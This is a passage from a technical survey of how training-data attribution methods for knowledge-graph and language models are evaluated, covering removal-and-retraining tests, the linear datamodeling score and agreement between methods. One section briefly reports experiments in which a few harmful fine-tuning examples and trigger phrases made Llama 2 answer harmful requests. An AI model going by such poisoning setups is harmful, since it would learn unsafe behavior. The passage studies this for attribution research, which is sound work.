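Lonardi and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with ComplEx on FB15K-237. They took 50 random test triples that the model ranked first and explained each one with CRIAGE, Data Poisoning, the AnyBURL explainer and two versions of Kelpie. For each method, they deleted all 50 explanations together and retrained the model.

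| Method | Average number of triples | Average fall in rank | MRR | Answers still first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 places | 0.821 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 places | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 0.28 places | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 places | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 places | 0.973 | 96% |

Even with the most damaging explanations, 36 of the 50 answers stayed in first place. The other 14 fell about two places on average, which would still leave them among the new model's top answers. The deleted triples were therefore at most a small part of what made these answers plausible. Lonardi and colleagues also note that many of the 50 predictions kept the same rank under every method.

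Kelpie is supposed to stop searching once it finds a set of triples with a large enough estimated effect. Its explanations averaged 3.92 triples, with a limit of four, which suggests that it rarely found such a set. These longer explanations displaced only three more answers than Kelpie's single triples.

With so few predictions, individual cases can determine the averages. After CRIAGE's deletions, only two answers lost first place. The published figures are consistent only with one falling to second and the other to seventh, so a single answer accounts for six of the seven places lost. The AnyBURL explainer displaced seven answers, six to second place and one to third, so its average fall in rank is almost the same as CRIAGE's even though it changed far more predictions.

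Lonardi and colleagues did not report a random baseline, but the CRIAGE result partly shows how many answers retraining alone displaces. After CRIAGE deleted 50 triples and the model was retrained from scratch, 48 answers stayed first, so retraining by itself probably displaces very few answers in this setup. If so, the 14 displacements under Kelpie are mostly due to removing its explanations. By contrast, random deletions in the experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues displaced 49% of ComplEx's first-place answers on the same graph, more than Kelpie's four-triple explanations displaced here.

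### Why other experiments found larger effects

The eXpath experiments include the same five methods on the same model and graph, and their effects are about twice as large.

| Method | First places lost, Lonardi and colleagues | First places lost, Sun and colleagues | Fall in MRR, Lonardi and colleagues | Fall in MRR, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 4% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
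| AnyBURL explainer | 14% | 29.0% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Data Poisoning | 20% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 18.7% |
| Kelpie, one triple | 22% | 39.5% | 11.8% | 23.8% |
| Kelpie, up to four | 28% | 58.1% | 17.9% | 43.4% |

The difference also appears when every method deletes a single triple, so explanation length cannot account for it. Kelpie's longer explanations are limited to four triples in both experiments.

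Chance could explain some of the gaps but not all of them. With 50 predictions, a figure such as 28% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and 58.1% is far outside that range. The gap for CRIAGE, however, is a handful of predictions.

The samples differ in size and in how predictions were ranked. Lonardi and colleagues define the rank by predicting the object of a triple. Sun and colleagues averaged the results for predicting the object and the subject, and required the right answer to come first in at least one direction. Subjects are often harder to predict. If the triple is (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), the model has to rank Obama above all the other people who might be American but whose nationality is missing from the graph. With so many plausible candidates, the right answer can more easily lose first place. There were also 100 explanations to delete at once instead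 of 50, which makes it more likely that one deletion affects another prediction, though this effect is probably small in a graph with 272,000 training triples.

The training settings are another likely cause. Lonardi and colleagues first trained ComplEx with the settings in Kelpie's public code. The model ranked answers well, but its loss on held-out triples kept rising during training, a common sign of overfitting. They chose new settings, which stopped the rise but reduced the MRR on test triples from 0.365 to 0.311. Sun and colleagues write that they kept the standard training parameters, which may mean the ones that Lonardi and colleagues rejected. An overfitted model might depend more on individual facts, so removing them might harm its predictions more. Neither paper tests this by running the same methods on the same predictions with both settings.

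The five methods rank in the same order in both experiments and on both measures, from CRIAGE to Kelpie with several triples. The order seems to hold when the settings and sample change, at least for this model and graph. The effect sizes do change, so a result such as "removing the explanation displaces 58% of the answers" depends on the training setup as much as on the explanations.

### Choosing a measure

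Lonardi and colleagues object to judging explanations by MRR alone because it heavily weights changes near the top of the list. A fall from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, about as much as a fall from second place to the bottom.

The average fall in rank counts every place lost equally. In their earlier example of two predictions that both start at rank 2, the average fall is 3 if the ranks become (2, 8) and 1 if they become (3, 3) or (2, 4), so it does not favor (3, 3) over (2, 4) as MRR does. But one extreme case can dominate the average, as the CRIAGE result shows. Counting the answers that remain in the top two supplements the average, giving one for (2, 8), none for (3, 3) and one for (2, 4). The usual cutoffs of 1 and 10 would not distinguish the three cases.

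Lonardi and colleagues recommend using several measures together or, as in their own experiment, testing only predictions that start at the same rank. A shared starting rank makes the share of answers still ranked first easy to interpret, and differences in MRR at least have a common starting point. For particularly important predictions, they suggest reporting the individual ranks.

MRR is still a reasonable choice if users only see the first few answers, since a fall from first to second then matters more than one from 40th to 41st. A more general weakness is that all of these measures use ranks. Two nearly tied answers can change places after a trivial change in their scores, and an answer that was far ahead can lose most of its lead and stay first. When Lonardi and colleagues trained ComplEx, the loss rose, but this did not show up in MRR or Hits@k. Reporting the change in probability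 alongside the ranks would reveal such effects.

### Weighing length against effect

Deleting a longer explanation usually does more damage, so methods that return different numbers of triples are difficult to compare. Lonardi and colleagues propose counting one explanation as better than another only if it is shorter without being less damaging, or more damaging without being longer. An explanation is called Pareto optimal if no other explanation is better in this sense.

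In their table, Kelpie and Data Poisoning are Pareto optimal. Deleting Kelpie's explanations does the most damage. Data Poisoning deletes only one triple, and it affects the average rank more than the remaining methods, which also delete one.

This rule prevents a method from looking better merely because it deletes more. But the verdicts can depend on small differences. Kelpie's single triples lose to Data Poisoning because they moved the 50 answers by 14 places in total instead of 15, yet they displaced one more answer from first place and lowered the MRR slightly more. Using either of those measures would reverse the result.

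The rule also leaves many comparisons undecided. Deleting every triple that mentions the subject would probably do more damage than any explanation in the table, so it would be Pareto optimal too, even though it would be too long to be a useful explanation. Comparing methods on explanations of the same length avoids this problem. For ComplEx on FB15K-237, Sun and colleagues report that eXpath's explanations lowered the MRR by 23.3% with one triple, 34.3% with two, 45.3% with four and 58.4% with eight.

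These figures would be easier to interpret next to the effect of deleting one, two, four and eight random neighbors. With DistMult, Lawrence and colleagues found that deleting ten random triples instead of one raised the share of changed answers from 35% to 45%. When they chose the triples with gradient rollback, the share rose from 38% to 58%, so about half of that increase could have come from deleting more triples.

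## Removing texts and retraining language models

Deleting one sentence from a language model's training data rarely has a measurable effect, whereas deleting one triple from a sparse knowledge graph can overturn a prediction. Other sentences usually contain the same information, and a fine-tuned model also keeps what it learned in pretraining. Language models also take longer to retrain, which makes it harder to do enough runs to average out random variation.

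Researchers have therefore adapted the test. Some delete large groups of texts, often a tenth of the training set or more. Others delete random subsets and check whether the attribution scores predict the effect. Most repeat only the fine-tuning stage, starting from the same pretrained model each time. This reduces the compute enough to make the test practical, but it changes how to interpret the results, since a deletion may have no effect only because the model had already learned the same thing in pretraining.

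### Predicting the effect of random removals

The usual measure for random subsets is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the one that Ilyas and Engstrom used to test MAGIC. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *TRAK*, the paper that presents the method of the same name. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing, for example, half of the examples.
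2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f(S_j)$ for the prediction.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, $g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the outputs and the sums, and average it over many predictions.

Suppose there are four training passages. A and B state that France is in Europe, C is about the border between France and Germany, and D describes a French territory in the Pacific. For the prediction "Europe", an attribution method gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and −1. The table lists every subset of two passages, with invented retraining results.

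| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Probability of "Europe" after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.84 |
| A and D | 2 | 0.75 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.74 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.30 |

The method ranks the pair A and B first, but it comes third after retraining, and the next two pairs each move up one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35), or 0.83.

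The error arises because A and B state the same fact, so adding their scores counts it twice. The probability drops sharply only when both are missing, so deleting one passage at a time would never reveal the drop. Training on random halves of the data can reveal it here, but not when a fact has many sources. If ten passages stated that France is in Europe, a random half of a large training set would lack all ten only about once in a thousand draws, and researchers often use just 100 subsets.

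The LDS can also depend very little on whether a method finds the most influential texts. Suppose the influences of 10,000 training texts add up. One text has an influence of 10 on a prediction, and the rest have influences of 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers. A method that gave the important text a positive score and every other text zero would have an LDS of about 0.1. A method that gave the important text zero and scored all the others correctly would have an LDS above 0.99. The first method is better for someone who wants to know which text mattered most.

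Randomness in training also lowers the LDS. If it causes as much variation in the output as the choice of subset does, even perfect predictions reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 half-size subsets and averaged their outputs, which would raise this maximum to about 0.91. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by holding the randomness fixed across training runs.

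A regression on such retraining results can also produce attribution scores, called datamodels. They predict the results of retraining on new subsets well but may require tens of thousands of retrained models. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers and on BERT, which they fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK predicted retraining results about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, on average. Influence functions, TracIn and representation similarity did much worse.

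When even repeated fine-tuning would take too long, researchers sometimes use the tail-patch score, which measures how much a little further training on the top-ranked texts improves the prediction. *LoRIF* finds that this score and the LDS agree closely on which attribution methods are better, except for representation similarity. But further training adds a text's effect a second time, so the score cannot show what the model would have predicted without that text.

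### Deleting a tenth of the training data

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), discussed earlier, ran an early removal test on two tasks. The model had to classify the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative, and, in the inference task, judge whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples for each task, training only the output layer and the last four of its twelve layers. Even so, computing the influence scores for one prediction took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

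They explained 50 sentiment and 30 inference predictions. The inference examples came from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but entails it only half the time. For each prediction, they deleted 1,000 training examples, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence. They repeated this for four groups of examples and with five random initializations.

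| Examples deleted | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Most negative influence | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

Deleting the examples with the most positive influence lowered confidence far more than random deletion did on both tasks. On the sentiment task, deleting examples with negative influence left confidence almost unchanged, while random deletion lowered it, so the method had probably found examples that were less useful than average. On the inference task, the difference between deleting examples with negative influence and deleting random ones was within the margins of error. Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions are reliable for BERT.

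That conclusion holds for large groups, but 1,000 examples are too many to read as an explanation, and the test does not show whether the top five are the right ones. The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. For one inference prediction, the paper shows four supporting examples, all with the predicted label, and two opposing ones, both with the other label. If most of the 1,000 supporting examples share the predicted label, deleting them makes that label rarer in training, which could lower the model's confidence in it for any input. A stricter baseline would delete 1,000 random examples with the predicted label.

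Han and colleagues also compared influential examples with highlighted words. In sentiment analysis, deleting the word that most supported the prediction left 65% of the ten most influential examples in place, compared with 84% for a word of medium importance. In natural language inference, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction had the largest effect, leaving only 33% in place. They suggest that highlighting words suits sentiment analysis, where single words often decide the answer, better than inference, which depends on how words relate.

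### Word overlap as a shortcut

The influential examples also pointed to a possible flaw in the inference model. It correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager", but the supporting examples didn't involve a change between active and passive verbs. One used the sentence "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. In all of them, the two sentences shared many words, so the model may have learned to predict entailment from this overlap. Researchers call such a misleading regularity in training data an artifact.

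To measure this for a single prediction, Han and colleagues fitted a curve relating each training example's influence to its word overlap. A positive coefficient on the squared term means that overlap is high among both the most helpful and the most harmful examples. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for HANS examples whether or not the model predicted entailment, so the model seemed to respond to overlap in both cases. For 50 ordinary inference examples, the coefficient was only 0.00065.

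They then added a negation to HANS hypotheses that followed from their premises, turning "The lawyers saw the professor" into "The lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while that for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. This suggests the two artifacts compete, with negation counting as evidence against entailment.

Han and colleagues caution that finding an artifact among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. The HANS sentences overlap completely, so a method that favors similar-looking examples would return overlapping pairs even if the model did not rely on overlap. A more direct test, which they did not run, would be to delete the high-overlap training pairs, retrain, and see whether the model still predicts entailment as readily on HANS.

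### Attributing a prediction to part of a text

In their 2021 paper on text classifiers, Zhang and colleagues score spans, meaning phrases or clauses within a training text. They replace the gradient of the training example, $\nabla L(z)$, with

$$\nabla L(z)-\nabla L(z_{-s})$$

where $z_{-s}$ is the same text with the span $s$ masked. The difference isolates what the span contributes to the gradient. They can do the same for a span of the text being classified, so an explanation can link one phrase to another. They apply this both to influence functions and to a variant of TracIn that replaces the saved checkpoints with slightly altered copies of the final model.

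They fine-tuned the last two layers of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, to judge the sentiment of a review toward one aspect, such as a restaurant's service. They used three measures. Semantic agreement is the average cosine similarity between the model's vector for the explained text or span and its vectors for the top-ranked training texts or spans. Label agreement is the share of top-ranked examples with the same sentiment label. The third measure is the accuracy lost after deleting the highest-ranked 20% or 50% of the training set and retraining. The table gives the results for restaurant reviews, with both agreement measures computed on the top ten examples.

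| Method | Semantic agreement | Label agreement | Accuracy lost, 20% deleted | Accuracy lost, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, whole texts | 0.14 | 22% | 9.8 | 28.6 |
| Influence function, training spans | 0.17 | 26% | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Influence function, spans in both texts | 0.22 | 65% | 3.6 | 18.1 |
| TracIn variant, whole texts | 0.16 | 38% | 9.8 | 22.3 |
| TracIn variant, training spans | 0.23 | 9% | 11.9 | 5.6 |
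| TracIn variant, spans in both texts | 0.24 | 78% | 16.1 | 18.1 |

Using spans in both texts gave the best agreement on both measures. The retraining results are erratic. For two of the methods, deleting half the data did less damage than deleting a fifth, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the variation. Zhang and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suggest that retraining may be an unreliable measure.

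But the results could also arise because the methods are poor at finding important examples, or because the reviews are so redundant that it hardly matters which ones remain. Random deletions and repeated runs would help to separate these possibilities, but the comparison includes no random deletions. The deletions were also based on scores summed over all 200 test cases, so the test did not check the explanation of any single prediction.

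Semantic agreement can't replace removing texts and retraining the model, because it measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Any method that searches for similar vectors would also tend to do well on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They hold that a faithful score should depend only on the final model, so they used their own span method, computed from that model alone, as the reference. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.60 for the version with slightly altered copies of the model, 0.59 for the influence function, and 0.55 for the version with checkpoints from the last three epochs. They acknowledge that the reference may not be a valid explanation. The 0.60 is surprisingly low, since the altered copies were only one small training step away from the final model. If such a small change reorders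 the list this much, the reference is probably unstable too.

### Negative results on larger models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025) tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They compared representation similarity with gradient similarity and two kinds of influence function. One kind used LiSSA, and the other used DataInf, which saves time by averaging the inverses of single-example Hessians instead of inverting their average.

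For each prediction, they decided in advance which group of training examples should be most influential. The table shows, for Llama 2, how often the top-ranked example came from that group.

| Expected group | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
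| Same emotion, of five | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same way of altering a sentence, of ten | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem, of ten | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Same trigger phrase for harmful answers, of five | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

For the harmful examples, retraining supports the choice of group. After fine-tuning on benign examples alone, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests. With 20 harmful examples mixed in, it did so for 90.5%. As a group, the harmful examples were clearly responsible, yet for a request about insider trading, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper first. (The score covers every word of an answer, so a shared format such as a numbered list may have contributed.)

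The other groups rest on the assumption that training examples from the same group affect a prediction most. But a sentence labeled "fearful" might affect how the model classifies an angry sentence more than most angry sentences do, by shifting the boundary between the two. Li and colleagues checked their assumption by fine-tuning new models only on the examples that each method had selected. For emotions and altered sentences, the examples selected by representation similarity produced better models. For arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full training set. This check resembles a test of sufficient explanations, but it covers a whole set of predictions at once. It shows which examples are useful for learning the task, and the original model may have depended on different ones.

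Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failures, the first of which is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. Damping, they say, then makes the inverse Hessian nearly proportional to the identity matrix, which would reduce an influence function to gradient similarity. But their proof uses a series that converges only if every curvature is smaller than the damping, and low rank does not ensure this. With damping of 0.1, the inverse should multiply the gradient's component along a direction of curvature 10 by about 0.1, but the approximation multiplies it by 10.

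LiSSA and gradient similarity gave almost identical results, but this may simply be because Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only ten steps, whereas Koh and Liang used ten repeats of 5,000 steps. In the basic scheme, ten steps multiply directions with curvatures of 0.01 and 0.001 by 10.5 and 10.9 instead of the correct 100 and 1,000, so stopping that early leaves out most of the information in the Hessian.

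The second proposed cause is that fine-tuning may not have converged. During fine-tuning, the gradient methods' accuracy was low and unstable, while representation similarity did well throughout. This fits the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues described.

The third is that parameter changes do not correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on benign and on harmful examples moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made it unsafe. This is a weak objection to influence functions because they multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the loss on the prediction, so two changes of the same size can have very different estimated effects.

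The methods still failed as Li and colleagues ran them. Representation similarity found the expected examples in the same data, so redundancy alone cannot explain the failures, and poor estimates are the likelier cause.

### Retraining results from 2025 and 2026

The LDS can vary widely, as recent tests on small language models show. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a test on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. The method avoids the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the model. Its best LDS, after a wide search for good settings, was 0.11 across 100 models retrained on random halves of the data. By itself, such a low score could reflect poor estimates, chance in training, or training examples whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

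In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) make these easier to tell apart by testing several methods on the same retrained models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and averaged the LDS over 50 test passages.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 (±0.005) |
| SOURCE | 0.387 (±0.039) |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 (±0.015) |
| TrackStar | 0.184 (±0.015) |

SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. TrackStar is a form of influence function that compresses the gradients to save storage.

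MAGIC's score provides the independent confirmation that the earlier results lacked. It also helps explain why the other methods scored low. Like them, MAGIC predicts each outcome by adding up one score per example, and its predictions were almost always right. Redundancy and chance therefore cannot have made these outcomes unpredictable, so the other methods must have estimated the influences poorly. Part of the gap may still come from MAGIC's focus on one training run.

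The top of the list can be right even when the LDS is poor. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes TRAK's errors mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. It finds that treating the model as linear causes substantial errors but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Shortening the gradients too much can destroy that separation. Language models usually have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, so these results may not apply to them.

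Deleting the top-ranked texts tests the list more directly. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 that uses random deletion as a baseline. The test ranks the training passages by their total influence on 50 validation passages, so it evaluates one list for all 50.

Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biosecurity. They then used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a set of multiple-choice questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. MAGIC had clearly found tokens that affected average performance on the benchmark. But an explanation of a single answer would have to use far fewer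 than these 13 million tokens, and the effect of removing so few could again be too small to measure.

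## Agreement between methods and between training runs

Comparing the lists that different methods produce requires no retraining, so researchers can do it even for models too large for removal tests. Such comparisons can expose errors but can't show that an explanation is right. If two methods both estimate leave-one-out influence but list different documents for the answer "Europe", at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. If one estimates influence and the other measures similarity, each list can be correct about what its method measures. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that methods differ even in how they define influence, and argues that this variety is not a defect. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that they are right, because methods that use the same approximation tend to make the same mistakes.

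### Influence functions and nearest neighbors on BERT

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 6,920 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 sentence pairs for inference, reaching accuracies of 90.6% and 71.2%. For each task, they used several methods to score every pairing of 100 test examples with 500 training examples, then computed the rank correlations between the methods' scores. *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors* (Pezeshkpour, 2022) gives the full results, including how many of the top ten examples two methods share. The gradient methods in this table use only BERT's last layer.

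| Pair of methods | Correlation, sentiment | Top ten shared, sentiment | Correlation, inference | Top ten shared, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function and gradient dot product | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Influence function and representer points | 0.87 | 51% | 0.80 | 70% |
| Influence function and gradient cosine | −0.09 | 2% | 0.83 | 2% |
| Influence function and representation cosine | 0.22 | 1% | 0.49 | 1% |
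| Gradient cosine and representation cosine | 0.70 | 97% | 0.56 | 71% |
| Representation cosine and representation dot product | 0.96 | 4% | 0.98 | 9% |

A high correlation between two methods' full rankings is very weak evidence that they share the same top examples. The last two methods in the table order the training examples almost identically, but on average they share less than one of their top ten. An explanation consists of the top few examples, so the overlap matters more here than the correlation.

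Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that similarity methods and gradient methods rank examples differently. Judging by the top-ten figures, the rankings also seem to depend on whether a method divides out the lengths of the vectors. One reason is that, in the last layer, an example's gradient is its vector multiplied by the model's error on it. With two classes, the error can change only the gradient's length and sign, so the cosine of two gradients equals the cosine of the two vectors, with the sign reversed if the labels differ. Gradient cosine and representation cosine therefore select the same sentiment examples whenever the nearest neighbors have the same label. Their 97% overlap is close to a mathematical identity, so it is not independent confirmation.

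Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggested, based on the perfect match in the first row, that the Hessian may be unnecessary. The match may also be an artifact, as with the ten-step LiSSA runs of Li and colleagues. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a large scaling factor to help LiSSA converge, which also leaves out most of the Hessian's information unless LiSSA runs for many steps.

They also ran a removal test on 50 test examples per task, deleting the 50 or 500 training examples that each method ranked highest. The table shows how far the probability of the original answer fell.

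| Method | Sentiment, 50 deleted | Sentiment, 500 deleted | Inference, 50 deleted | Inference, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Relative influence | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
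| Representation cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Representation dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |

Relative influence is a cosine version of the influence function, and it has the same top 50 examples as gradient cosine. On the inference task, deleting these 50 examples lowered the probability by 0.068 in one retraining run and 0.030 in the other, so retraining alone can produce a difference of about 0.04. Most of the differences in the columns for 50 deletions are no larger than that.

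Deleting the 500 training examples ranked highest by any of the methods lowered the model's confidence far more than deleting 500 at random. Representation similarity did about as well as the gradient methods on the sentiment task, but somewhat worse than influence functions on the inference task. On sentiment, influence functions and the cosine similarity of representations shared only about 5% of their top 50 examples, yet deleting either method's top 500 roughly halved the model's confidence. If many training sentences have the same effect on the model, two methods can find different sets of them and both score well on a removal test.

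Further tests also favored the methods that divide out vector length. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recomputed the scores on a BERT model with random parameters, since scores that reflect what a model learned should change completely. Most correlations with the original scores were near zero, but on sentiment they were −0.30 for influence functions and −0.22 for representer points. Another test used inference examples that BERT wrongly judged to be entailments, probably because the two sentences shared many words. Word overlap averaged 56% in the training pairs that representation cosine ranked first and 55% for gradient cosine, compared with 43% for influence functions and 40% for random pairs. Ranking by sentence vectors from a separate model gave only 38%, so ordinary textual similarity doesn't explain the higher overlap.

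In the third test, each training sentence served as its own test example. Representation cosine ranked the sentence itself first every time and gradient cosine did so in 96% of cases, but influence functions did in only 0.01%, because they returned the same few high-loss examples for almost any sentence. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object to this kind of test because a typical sentence may lie far from the boundary between the classes. Deleting it would then barely move the boundary, whereas deleting an unusual sentence near the boundary could change the prediction for both sentences. An influence function that fails the test may therefore still estimate influence correctly, although a list that hardly changes from one prediction to the next does little to explain any of them.

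### Twelve methods on newer language models

Schoenegger and Roth extended the comparison in 2026 to seven models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and a fact-tracing benchmark. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared twelve methods on 1,000 random training documents. Four methods use gradients, one of them with an approximate Hessian, and three use the model's internal states. Two compare documents using outside embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and three count shared words, including BM25, a standard search formula. These last five methods do not depend on the model whose predictions need explaining.

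They measured agreement in three ways:

- *Representational alignment* asks whether two methods treat the same pairs of documents as similar. Each method gives every document a vector, and the dot products between all the documents form a table. The measure is essentially the cosine between the two methods' tables, after centering.
- *Functional alignment* is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction, averaged over predictions.
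- *Cross-method predictability* uses 2,000 random pairs of documents for each prediction. A logistic regression learns from four-fifths of the pairs to predict which document the second method ranks higher, given only the difference between the first method's scores. The measure is its accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Within a family, representational alignment was generally high, but rank correlations were only moderate, except between the two embedding models. Across families, both measures were weak, and the correlation between gradient scores and outside embeddings was negligible. Predictability was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for pairs of a word-count method and an embedding method. The groupings were fairly stable across models and tasks, although individual figures varied. For example, predictability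 between the Hessian-based scores and one of the other gradient methods was only 56% on general instructions, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets.

The methods disagreed partly because they measure similarity differently. Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbors that four of the methods found for selected documents. BM25 often matched phrases from recurring prompt templates, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the structure of the answer. Some of these groups mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends, though the texts have little in common. Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods are more faithful.

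Earlier researchers often found that very different methods do about equally well on practical tasks, even when their rank correlations are low. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods may agree on which of two documents matters more, and that this is enough for tasks such as selecting training data. They found this pattern most clearly between gradient similarity and the Hessian-based scores, which had high predictability but a rank correlation they call negligible.

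However, one of their rank correlations, Kendall's, measures agreement on random pairs. It equals the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, so 75% agreement gives a correlation of 0.5. Predictability can be high while the average correlation is near zero only if the direction of the correlation changes from one prediction to another. Suppose two methods agree on 75% of pairs for half of the predictions and on 25% for the other half. The correlations are then 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Predictability is still 75% for both halves, because the regression is fitted separately for each prediction and can learn to reverse the first method's order. Anyone who used the first method as a substitute for the second because it requires less computation would order most pairs wrongly for half of the predictions, without knowing which half.

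The proposed account also explains the least about comparisons between families, which most need explaining. Predictability there was mostly below 65%, so there is little agreement even on pairs. The BERT removal test suggests a simpler reason for the disagreement: quite different lists can pass the same test. Schoenegger and Roth leave for future work whether predictability forecasts performance on practical tasks.

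### How the network and the test example affect accuracy

A method should also work about equally well from one model to the next. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with actual retraining in image classifiers and in a small network for classifying iris flowers. For the flower network, the rank correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights (weight decay) but 0.51 without it, even though they computed the Hessian exactly. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

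For larger networks, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, deleted each in turn, and trained the existing model a little further. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, several deep networks reached 0.6 or more. In the smallest network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images with high loss. These figures are rough, because a correlation based on 40 deletions has a standard error of up to 0.16.

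On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They say that changes of this size can outweigh the effect of removing an image, and suggest measuring the influence of groups instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear, so in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* they re-examined such experiments and the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

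### The same method on two training runs

K and Søgaard tested stability more directly. They trained small image classifiers on about 1,000 examples to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, or As from Bs. They then retrained the classifiers, changing only the random starting values, and compared the influence scores from the two runs. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the share of the top tenth of training examples that both runs had in common. Chance would give an overlap of 10%.

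| Method | Correlation, digits | Top tenth shared, digits | Correlation, letters | Top tenth shared, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.00 | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% | 0.94 | 63% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% | 0.90 | 64% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.91 | 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 0.82 | 35% |

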